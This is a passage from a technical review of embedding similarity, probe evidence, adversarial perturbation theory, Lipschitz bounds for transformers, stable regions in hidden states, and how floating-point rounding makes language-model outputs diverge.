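In the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1), subtracting the average of the two vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Standardisation likewise subtracts each coordinate's average across a whole collection, then divides by its standard deviation so that no coordinate dominates because of its scale. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines agreed better with people's judgements of word similarity after standardisation. Whitening also removes correlations between coordinates.

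Hämmerl and colleagues tested corrections on a task that uses cosine similarity to find a sentence's translation among about a thousand candidates. They used embeddings from the eighth layer of XLM-RoBERTa and averaged the results over 36 languages.

| Vectors | Average cosine of random pairs | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, unchanged | 0.92 | 50.35% |
| Without 18 large coordinates | 0.47 | 60.09% |
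| After whitening | Near 0 | 70.03% |
| Multilingual S-BERT, unchanged | 0.35 | 85.17% |
| Multilingual S-BERT after whitening | Near 0 | 87.35% |

Whitening added nearly 20 points without further training, so the vectors already contained useful information that cosine similarity didn't capture. But multilingual S-BERT, an encoder trained to place similar sentences together, did much better without any correction. Whitening helped it only slightly on translation and made it slightly worse at predicting people's similarity ratings. Dominant coordinates are therefore mainly a problem for vectors taken straight from a language model, and much less of one for encoders like those in most routers and caches.

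### How much the probe results prove

Nastase and Merlo trained a separate probe for each kind of vector, which weakens the evidence from perpendicular vectors. There is little reason to expect the distance between two kinds of vector to predict how well separate probes perform on them. If you rotate every vector x in a collection, you can rotate the probe's weights w in the same way and get the same scores, because (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x for any rotation R. If you instead reverse the sign of every coordinate, each new vector has a cosine of −1 with the old one, but a newly trained probe could do equally well.

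A rotation also leaves the distances between sentences unchanged. A router relies on those distances, but Nastase and Merlo did not study them, so their results don't directly test whether neighbouring questions get similar scores. They also did not study generative models, the kind behind chatbots, or encoders trained for similarity. The example with (10, 1) and (10, −1) still applies within a single space, but it shows only that close vectors can behave differently, not how often they do.

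RoBERTa's low CLS scores may not show a lack of information either. On 12 of the 19 word-form tasks, the score was between 0.333 and 0.338. If the benchmark uses macro-F1, which averages an accuracy measure over the labels, a probe that always gives the same answer scores exactly 1/3 on a balanced two-label task. The probes therefore seem to have learned almost nothing on these tasks. Yet on a task from another collection, identifying whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the CLS vector scored 0.771, not far below the average vector's 0.813. The huge dominant coordinates may have made the probes hard to train, but the study did not test this.

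In another experiment, Nastase and Merlo avoided the problem of separate probes by training a system on one kind of vector and testing it on another. They used 4,004 artificial English sentences with 14 phrase patterns, which differ in how many phrases a sentence has and whether each is singular or plural. The system compresses each sentence's 768-number vector to five numbers, then uses those to pick the one sentence with the same pattern from eight candidates.

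| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.999 | 0.936 | 0.325 | 0.997 |
| Average | CLS | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.174 | 0.999 |
| CLS | CLS | 0.896 | 0.789 | 0.227 | 0.955 |
| CLS | Average | 0.910 | 0.793 | 0.130 | 0.971 |

A system trained on Electra's average vectors worked just as well on its CLS vectors without retraining, even though the two were almost perpendicular. The two kinds of vector must therefore represent this information in much the same way. RoBERTa's CLS vectors also did well, which is further evidence that the earlier probes had missed usable information. The system mostly failed on DeBERTa, so we can't tell from this experiment whether DeBERTa's two kinds of vector also represent the information similarly.

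Fixed offsets could explain how Electra's average and CLS vectors are perpendicular but interchangeable. Suppose s is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and a sentence has the average vector (10, 0, s) and the CLS vector (0, 10, s). The cosine between the two is 1/101, about 0.01, but a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) recovers s from either vector. The average vectors of a singular and a plural sentence, which the probe tells apart, have a cosine of 0.98. Nobody has shown that Electra's vectors have this structure, but it would produce the observed results.

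### Why neighbours can work better than cosine values

A list of nearest neighbours uses only the order of distances, so it can be useful even when the distances themselves are not. If we add a third vector, (10, 0.8), to the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1), its cosine with (10, 1) is 0.9998, compared with 0.98 for (10, −1). Both pass a cutoff of 0.95, but (10, 0.8) is the nearest neighbour of (10, 1), and the probe gives the same answer for (10, 0.8) as for (10, 1). When a dominant coordinate is the same for all the vectors, the remaining coordinates decide the order.

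Predicting performance from nearby embeddings fails if the dominant coordinate varies too much. In Euclidean distance, (10, 1) is 3 away from (7, 1), which gets the same answer, but only 2 away from (10, −1), which gets a different one. Neighbours are reliable only if irrelevant differences are small compared with relevant ones, or if enough known examples lie nearby.

Vision and language models are also more alike in which items they place as neighbours than in how far apart they place those neighbours. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared how the two kinds of model arrange the same items. They shuffled the pairing between the models' items to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance, then corrected for it. Agreement on which items were neighbours remained significant, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did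 not.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separated the two kinds of agreement with a sliding scale. If two models list the same neighbour, it counts fully when its rescaled distance is the same in both, and less when the distances D₁ and D₂ differ:

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

For distances of 0.5 and 0.6, the weight is 0.83 at the tolerant setting τ = 1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. As the researchers made the test stricter, agreement fell, and so did the tendency for more capable models to agree more. The same pattern held for the links that join a whole collection together, so the result isn't limited to close neighbours.

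A distance cutoff is therefore unlikely to carry over from one model to another. A cosine similarity of 0.9 would be unusually low for two sentences in XLM-RoBERTa's output layer, where random pairs average 0.99, but very high in multilingual S-BERT's output layer, where they average 0.27. A rank cutoff, such as the ten nearest questions, has a more stable meaning across models.

### Neighbour overlap as a predictor of performance

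*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that neighbourhood structure is related to performance. The researchers tested 25 encoders on datasets of paired texts, such as questions with their answers or sentences with their translations. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of both texts and measured the overlap between the two lists. If question 1 is closest to questions 2, 3 and 4, and answer 1 is closest to answers 2, 3 and 9, the overlap for three neighbours is two thirds.

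They averaged the overlap for each encoder, ranked the encoders by that average, and compared this ranking with the encoders' ranking on the benchmark. The table shows the rank correlations when the encoders received the texts without added instructions.

| Dataset | Paired texts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Tatoeba, ten languages | Sentence and English translation | 0.888 to 0.968 |
| WebFAQ, 12 languages other than English | Question and answer | 0.864 to 0.953 |
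| WebFAQ, English | Question and answer | 0.620 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science question and answer | 0.890 |
| SummEval | News article and summary | 0.643 |
| RTE3, four languages | Statement and contradiction | −0.230 to 0.389 |

The choice of ten neighbours doesn't explain these high correlations. With one of the worst neighbourhood sizes, the correlation for ARC-Challenge was still 0.781.

Part of the relationship is built into the tests, though. An encoder scores well on the translation benchmark by placing a sentence near its translation, and two texts in nearly the same place will usually have the same neighbours. The mix of encoders probably also raises the correlations in other languages, because several were built for English only and would do badly on both measures in Greek or Finnish. In English, where that difference disappears, the WebFAQ correlation fell to 0.620. The mix of encoders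 can't be the whole explanation, because ARC-Challenge is also in English.

These scores also measure how well an encoder matches texts, whereas a router has to predict whether a separate language model will answer correctly. On ARC-Challenge, an encoder succeeds by finding the right answer among the stored ones, not by working it out. The correlations also compare whole encoders, so they don't show that any particular pair of neighbours will get the same result.

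An encoder scores well on the contradictions in RTE3 by placing contradictory statements far apart, and shared neighbours do not help with that. Myntti and colleagues got better results on RTE3 by re-expressing the embeddings in 32 statistically independent coordinates and measuring how strongly the difference between paired texts was concentrated in a few of them. This measure's correlations with the RTE3 scores ranged from 0.414 to 0.706, although the dataset has only 90 pairs per language.

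They then shuffled the pairs to find out what the second measure was detecting. For English and Greek translations, its correlation with performance fell from 0.904 to 0.218, so it had depended on matching each sentence with its own translation. For English contradictions, the correlation barely changed, from 0.414 to 0.436. There, the measure was detecting a general separation between the two groups of statements, which a list of each statement's neighbours doesn't capture.

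## The mathematics of small perturbations with large effects

The probe that gives opposite answers for (10, 1) and (10, −1) shows how much the direction of a difference matters in two dimensions. Direction matters much more when embeddings have thousands of coordinates.

### How direction affects a linear score

Suppose a model computes a score s(x) = w · x + b and answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. The score changes most, by e‖w‖, when a perturbation of length e points along w. In a random direction, the change is typically only about e‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

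The shortest path to the boundary, where the score is 0, is also parallel to w, and its length, the margin, is |s(x)|/‖w‖. With a score of 0.1 and weights of length 2, the margin is 0.05. Doubling w and b doubles the score but leaves the margin unchanged, so a high score alone doesn't mean that a decision is stable.

Suppose an embedding has 4,096 coordinates, so that √d is 64, and a margin of 0.05. A perturbation of length 0.05 along w reaches the boundary. In a typical random direction, only about 1/64 of the length lies along w, so the perturbation has to be about 64 times longer, or 3.2. If the embedding has length 1, that is more than three times its length. A random perturbation of length 0.5, ten times the margin, has less than a one in ten billion chance of crossing the boundary.

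### Many tiny changes at once

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, limited how far each coordinate could move instead of limiting the total length. If every coordinate may move by up to e, the most effective perturbation moves each one by e in the direction that raises the score (or lowers it, if that is the aim). The score then changes by

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

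which is e times d times the average size of a weight. The total therefore grows with the number of coordinates, although no coordinate moves by more than e. If w has length 1 and its 4,096 weights all have the same size, each is 1/64 and they add up to 64. Moving every coordinate by just 0.0008 is then enough to cross a margin of 0.05. If the signs are random, the small changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.0008.

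*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reports early experiments on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changes chosen to cause errors, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, made a small network misread every digit. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% of the digits.

Training on random noise also gave little protection, because random noise seldom produces a harmful example. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by an attack. After training with two kinds of random noise, the error rate was still between 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on attacked digits lowered it to 17.9%.

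### Partly random directions and curved boundaries

An attacker may be able to search only some directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied this case by picking m directions at random and looking for the shortest perturbation, built from any mixture of them, that changes the label. Let r* be the shortest perturbation with no restriction, so that its length is the margin, and let r_S be the shortest one within the random directions. For linear scores, they proved that with high probability

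√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen probability, but not on d. Both approach 1 as m grows. The factor √(d/m) appears because m random directions typically capture about √(m/d) of the length of w.

An attacker with access to only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the margin. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, this mostly random perturbation needs a length of about 0.5, while a completely random one needs 3.2.

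When m is 1, the two limits are far apart because a single random direction may be almost perpendicular to w, so the factor of 64 is only a rough guide. The median random direction needs about 95 times the margin, and one in twenty needs more than 1,000 times.

Neural networks have curved boundaries. A boundary could bend towards a point, making random changes more likely to alter the output than the linear calculation suggests. Fawzi and colleagues extended their theorem to boundaries that are nearly flat. They measured flatness by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at its tightest bend, on either side, without crossing it. The theorem requires this radius to be at least 5ζ₂(d/m) times the margin.

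For 256 random directions out of 4,096, the theorem requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be about 100 times the margin for the result to hold with 80% probability. For a single random direction, it requires about 22 million times the margin, which means the boundary must be almost flat. The √d rule may well hold for more curved boundaries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In tests on four combinations of image classifier and dataset, the average perturbation needed was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the rule's prediction, even when m was only 1% of d. These networks date from 2016 or earlier and classify images, so the result is weaker evidence about language models.

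Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why networks are fragile assumes that a network is close to linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakens this explanation because it found that the networks it studied were less linear along attack directions than along random ones. The finding has less bearing on Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, which is about the shape of the boundary and not the scores on either side of it. Flawed training can't be the whole cause of fragility, since *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists several proofs that adversarial examples exist in networks with random weights.

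### Lipschitz constants and why they multiply

A Lipschitz constant limits how much any perturbation can do, whatever its direction. It is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. For a linear score, K is ‖w‖. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, K is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

If a model's best answer leads the second-best by g, and the difference between their scores has Lipschitz constant K, no perturbation shorter than g/K can reverse their order. A smaller K therefore guarantees the order against larger perturbations. With a lead of 2 and K = 10, the embedding can move any distance less than 0.2 without reversing the order.

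It is hard to find a small enough K for a deep network. If one layer stretches a difference by at most a factor of K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together stretch it by at most K₁K₂. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* gives limits for the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, that range from 2.75 to 11 and have a product of about 793,000.

Language models add each block's output h(x) to its input x, and the Lipschitz constant of x + h(x) is at most 1 plus that of h. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these blocks, two per layer. Even if every h had a Lipschitz constant of only 1, the bound for the whole model would be 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

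Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can give a bound that is far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer turns (a, b) into (10a, 0.1b) and the second turns (a, b) into (0.1a, 10b). Each has a constant of 10, so the bound for the pair is 100. Together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

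In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters, restricting the weights so that they could always calculate a Lipschitz bound. A model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

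Yet over 393,000 tokens, the largest activation (a number computed inside the network) in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. For a perturbation of one ten-billionth, the bound would allow a change of 10²⁵⁴, which is absurd given that the model's activations stayed below 200. Such a large bound allows enormous changes but is not evidence that they occur. Showing that a model is fragile requires finding two close inputs with very different outputs.

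### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, mix information between tokens through attention. Each token's new vector is a weighted average of the tokens' vectors (after a further matrix multiplication). The softmax function turns dot products between vectors into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that no single K works for all inputs to this operation. An example with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. Let x₁ = 0, x₂ = R and x₃ = −R, and let the first token weight token j in proportion to exp(x₁xⱼ). Because x₁ is 0, all three weights are equal and the first token's output is the average, 0.

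If R is 10, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.8, about 58 times the change in x₁. If R is 100, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 57.5, about 5,750 times the change in x₁. The weights shift faster when the other tokens are further apart, so for any proposed K, a large enough R makes the ratio of output change to input change exceed K.

Real models don't receive arbitrarily large vectors, because they rescale each vector before attention. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if no vector is longer than R, the constant for n tokens satisfies

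K ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ measure how much the layer's learned matrices can stretch a vector. The bound grows like √n, so a text 100 times as long has a bound about ten times as high. A slightly smaller bound holds for models like GPT, whose tokens draw only on earlier ones.

Castin and colleagues also showed that the worst case grows this fast at realistic lengths. Suppose every token puts nearly all its attention on the same token. If that token's vector moves by e, all n outputs move by about e, so the length of the combined change, about e√n, grows with n even though no single output has to move further.

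On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the measured sensitivity grew more slowly, roughly like the fourth root of n. At that rate, sensitivity doubles when a text becomes 16 times as long. On inputs built to be difficult, it grew like √n. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the model's vectors also became larger in longer texts. This is consistent with the bound, which assumes a fixed R.

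Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that depends on how a particular input distributes attention:

K(X) ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖)

Here X contains the tokens' vectors, P is the table of attention weights, and M(Pᵢ) describes how quickly token i's weights change as the dot products change. When two tokens share all the attention in proportions p and 1 − p, the size of M is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for an even split and about 0.02 when one token has 99%. Attention is therefore most sensitive to changes in the dot products when two tokens have nearly equal weights.

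Yudin and colleagues tested this bound on a large image model with 196 tokens per image, and it was tighter than Castin and colleagues' bound for every part they tested. It could be worse for very long inputs, because it can grow in proportion to n. They did not test it on language models.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) review this work in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and confirm that the known bounds are all local, holding only for a limited region of inputs. They also correct the constant for softmax from 1, the value given in earlier papers, to ½. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) combines the constants of attention and the other components into a finite constant for a whole transformer, which is possible when inputs are bounded. But a finite constant can still be far too large to guarantee anything useful.

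### From continuous scores to a single answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, its answer can change suddenly even though the scores change smoothly. The boundary between two tokens is the set of embeddings for which their scores are equal.

Suppose "Yes" scores 12.001 and "No" scores 12.000, with every other token far behind. A perturbation that lowers the score for "Yes" by 0.001 and raises the score for "No" by 0.001 switches the answer, though the probability of "Yes" falls only from 50.025% to 49.975%. Even an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the answer if it favours "No" and the two scores are close enough. The choice of token therefore has no Lipschitz constant, however small the scores' Lipschitz constants are.

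If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, it outputs "Yes" about half the time both before and after the change. Some of the apparent fragility comes from reducing nearly equal probabilities to one answer. But if a confident model has a steep score, a small perturbation can change the probabilities themselves substantially.

A long answer has many points where two tokens are nearly tied and a small perturbation can switch the model's choice. If a perturbation had a 0.1% chance of switching each token, independently of the rest, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance of at least one switch. The model then reads the new token before choosing the next, so the original and perturbed inputs now differ by a whole token. The rest of the answer can diverge, even though the original perturbation was tiny.

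### Why close embeddings usually agree but almost all have a close exception

If embeddings of length 1 are spread evenly in every direction in 4,096 dimensions, and a model answers yes or no for an embedding x according to the sign of w · x, then two embeddings at an angle θ get different answers with probability θ/180°. A perturbation of length e, chosen to change the answer, can do so for any embedding less than e from the boundary w · x = 0.

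| Distance | Cosine | Random pairs with the same answer | Embeddings that a chosen perturbation can flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 99.7% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 0.99875 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 93.6% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 100% |

At a distance of 0.05, 98.4% of random pairs of embeddings get the same answer, yet 99.9% of embeddings have a point within that distance that gets the opposite answer. Distance is therefore an excellent predictor of agreement on average, but it guarantees almost nothing about a particular pair. The exceptions are rare among random pairs because they lie in a small range of directions.

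Real embeddings are less evenly spread, which reduces the contrast between chosen and random directions for ordinary texts. Li estimated that the embeddings of benchmark questions vary in only about 2 to 28 independent directions. If a perturbation has to stay within 28 dimensions, a chosen direction is only about √28 ≈ 5.3 times as effective as a random one. Someone who edits a model's vectors directly isn't restricted to those dimensions.

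If a model makes errors on even a small share of inputs with random noise added, a typical noisy input is close to an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a theorem to bound this distance for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If a share μ < 1/2 of noisy inputs causes errors, the median distance from a noisy input to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

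For an error rate of 1%, this distance is 2.33σ. In 4,096 dimensions, the noise has a length of about 64σ, 27 times as long. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases the limit to 4.75σ. A flat boundary gives the greatest possible distance, so no other shape can exceed these limits. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for data on a sphere, for any model.

A classifier can also be perfectly accurate on its data and still have a tiny margin. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) give the example of square images that each contain one vertical or horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can sort all the images correctly by adding up the brightness of the pixels in each one.

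For images of 64 by 64 pixels and a = 0.0001, the classifier's margin is only 0.0064. Darkening every pixel by slightly more than 0.0001 flips its answer, even though the line hasn't moved. In a smaller version with four pixels, a more flexible classifier that detected the line's direction was also perfectly accurate, but flipping its answer took a clearly visible change. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model is fragile, and some fragility comes from relying on the wrong feature.

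kNN predictions tolerate such exceptions because they need only the average score to change smoothly. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) makes this assumption about the probability of each label. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly everywhere in a region, this assumption holds perfectly there. Yet two questions from the region, however close, would get different results 42% of the time if their results were independent.

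A kNN prediction can be fragile if it uses few neighbours. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that where labels are mixed and examples are dense enough, any small region contains one point whose k nearest neighbours all have one label and another whose k nearest neighbours all have the other. With evenly mixed labels, the ten nearest neighbours all have a given label at about one point in 1,000, and the 100 nearest almost never do.

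A router that averages over 100 neighbours still switches abruptly between two models where their estimated utilities are equal. If the estimates are accurate, the switch has little effect on average utility because the two models are about equally good choices there. But when a model switches between "Yes" and "No" on the same question, at least one of the answers is wrong.

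## Sudden output changes that occur without an attacker

Rounding error can be enough to change what a language model writes, even though a random perturbation seldom crosses a nearby decision boundary. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), the model always picked the highest-scoring token, but 104 of 150 outputs (69.3%) changed within 128 tokens when the prompts ran in batches of four instead of alone. When 60 of the prompts ran alone a second time, none of the outputs changed.

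Large Lipschitz bounds allow sudden output changes but don't show how they happen. Experiments that move a model's internal vectors by measured amounts explain them better.

### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved a hidden state from its value for one prompt to its value for another and observed the output.

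1. They ran the model on two prompts and recorded the last token's hidden state after the first layer, A for the first prompt and B for the second.
2. They ran the first prompt again, but replaced A with a point on the straight line between A and B.
3. They measured how far this moved the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

If α is the fraction of the way from A to B, the distance is

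d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F stands for the remaining layers, which still read the earlier tokens of the first prompt. The researchers used 50 values of α from 0 to 1 and divided each distance by d(1), so that every curve ends at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The small model Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. As α increased, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Two other dissimilar pairs showed the same pattern. For similar pairs, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly with α.

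Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts usually share a stable region, within which the output hardly changes, and that dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. The straight lines are weaker evidence than the jumps because dividing by d(1) hides the total size of the change. A straight line shows that the output changed steadily, but the total change could still be large. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

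Suppose, for example, that 80% of the change in output happens in a jump across the middle 10% of the path between the two prompts. The states at either end of that jump are only a tenth as far apart as the prompts, but most of the change in output occurs between them. Two states equally far apart near one end of the path have almost identical outputs.

However, the path covers the whole distance between two prompts, and only the step across the boundary is small. The flat ends suggest that the prompts' own states are well away from the boundary, at least in that direction. The experiment therefore shows that sharp boundaries exist, but not that ordinary prompts are close to them.

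Training creates the boundaries. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. The steepest part of the typical curve became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models.

They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Gemma may not be an exception, however. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found flat regions in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, though it used a different method, rotating a hidden state towards a chosen direction without changing its length.

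The same study found that models are slightly more sensitive along directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, than along mixtures of two such directions. At the typical measured exponent of about 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% longer than either one alone to have the same effect.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states from real text in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B lay in separate basins, with a barrier between them where the layers amplify small differences. Artificial states with similar statistics generally had no such barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996.

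Later layers also tended to move artificial states towards regions typical of real text, which helps explain why models tolerate most disturbances. Crossing a barrier can still have a large effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the hidden state of a single token into the basin associated with refusals made the model refuse a harmless request.

### Rounding errors that vanish or grow

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the order in which software for running models adds numbers depends partly on the size of the batch. A prompt's scores can therefore depend slightly on which other prompts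 the computer processes with it.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what happens to such small differences in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They added perturbations of length ε to the input embeddings and calculated

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

where v is a direction of length 1 and f(x) is the final hidden state. With unlimited precision, D would settle at a fixed value for each direction as ε became smaller. On a real computer, they found three regimes.

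- In the stable regime, the perturbation disappears through rounding and the output is identical to the last digit. For one prompt, this happened below about 10⁻¹⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic, with an average threshold of 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over 4,096 directions.
- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation is just large enough to change how some numbers round. These errors grow through the layers, and their size hardly depends on the perturbation's direction.
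- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation's real effect outweighs the rounding. At a length of 0.1, the directions to which the model is most sensitive had the largest effects, as ordinary mathematics predicts.

The stable regime exists because stored numbers have gaps between them. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁹ apart. A perturbation of length 10⁻¹⁰ spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each one by only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹², so a coordinate near 0.01 rounds back to its old value.

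Most of the measured changes in the chaotic regime were small. When Islam and colleagues moved the embeddings in tiny steps, most steps changed nothing and a few caused a jump, so the median change per unit of distance was 0, while the mean was between 263,000 and 8.8 million. The means are so large mainly because the calculation divides each jump by a tiny step size. The final hidden state never moved by more than about 0.015 in the reported results. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the top token's average lead over the runner-up stayed the same to four decimal places.

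The output is much less stable when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues created such a tie and tested a grid of perturbations up to 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions, with neighbouring points 10⁻¹⁰ apart. The winning token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs, and the grid split into roughly 800 separate patches that each had a single winning token. Near such a tie, distance is almost useless for predicting which token will win.

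Some of this sensitivity comes from limited numerical precision rather than from the function the model learned. In one direction, the measured sensitivity was above 900, while the theoretical value was 615. Averaging 100 runs with a little added noise brought the estimate down to about 600. With more precise arithmetic, the three regimes still appeared, but at smaller perturbations.

Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains the failure rates of 23% to 31% that earlier papers reported for systems where several AI agents work together. This is a hypothesis, because they did not test any such system.

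### How often rounding changes a token

In ordinary use, how often outputs change depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) compared outputs from the same prompts at different batch sizes. In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the 5,610 outputs per model changed. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used to run language models, 2.1% of outputs began with a different token, and 25% differed by the twentieth token. In float16, another 16-bit format that keeps more digits, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%.

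These results are compatible with the chaotic regime that Islam and colleagues found in 32-bit arithmetic, where errors can grow by a large factor and still be much smaller than the gap between the top two tokens' scores. Errors start out far larger in bfloat16. For example, the format can only represent numbers 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, so two tokens with slightly different scores may tie or swap places.

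Near-ties of this size are common. In *Vega-Fafnir*, the top two scores were within 0.25 of each other at 5.6% of positions in answers to GSM8K problems and 10.8% for ARC-Challenge. At those rates, a 128-token answer has about 7 positions on GSM8K, or 14 on ARC-Challenge, where a single rounding step could change the token.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) presents a partial remedy that stores a model's weights in 16 bits to save memory but performs every calculation in 32 bits.

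### How one changed token redirects the rest

Suppose a model is solving a word problem, and "First" and "Let" are almost equally likely to be the next token. Rounding can then determine which one the model outputs. Because each later token depends on the ones before it, the model may go on to write a list of steps after "First", but define a variable and write an equation after "Let".

An earlier change can affect more of the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) measures the affected stretch as T − t, where T is the output length and t is the position of the first different token. In a 1,000-token answer, a change at token 20 leaves 980 later tokens that may differ, while a change at token 990 leaves ten.

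It is hard to predict which runs will diverge. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and in several batches. With eight identical prompts in a batch, the output diverged at token 58 from the answer it gave alone, but with 32 and 128 it matched that answer exactly.

Different text often leads to the same final answer. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on 256 GSM8K problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. With ordinary generation, in which the model always picked the most likely token, only 2.3% of the final answers changed. The 69.3% in *Vega-Fafnir* counts any difference in wording, so it greatly overstates how often a user would get a different final answer.

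### Diverging reasoning traces

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering produces long texts, so there are many chances for a token to change. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added random perturbations of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to a prompt's input embeddings and had the model always pick the most likely token. In the 16-bit format they used, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.00049 apart, so these perturbations were close to the size of ordinary rounding errors.

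In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical tokens. The difference between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then the runs differed in one token, and their hidden states quickly moved far apart.

Jaca and colleagues tested whether attention carries the disturbance forward by limiting how many recent tokens the model could draw on.

- With a window of one token, the disturbance could not spread and the runs never diverged.
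- With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately.
- With medium windows, the disturbed prompt dropped out of view before any token changed, so the runs stayed identical.
- With large windows, they diverged after a delay.

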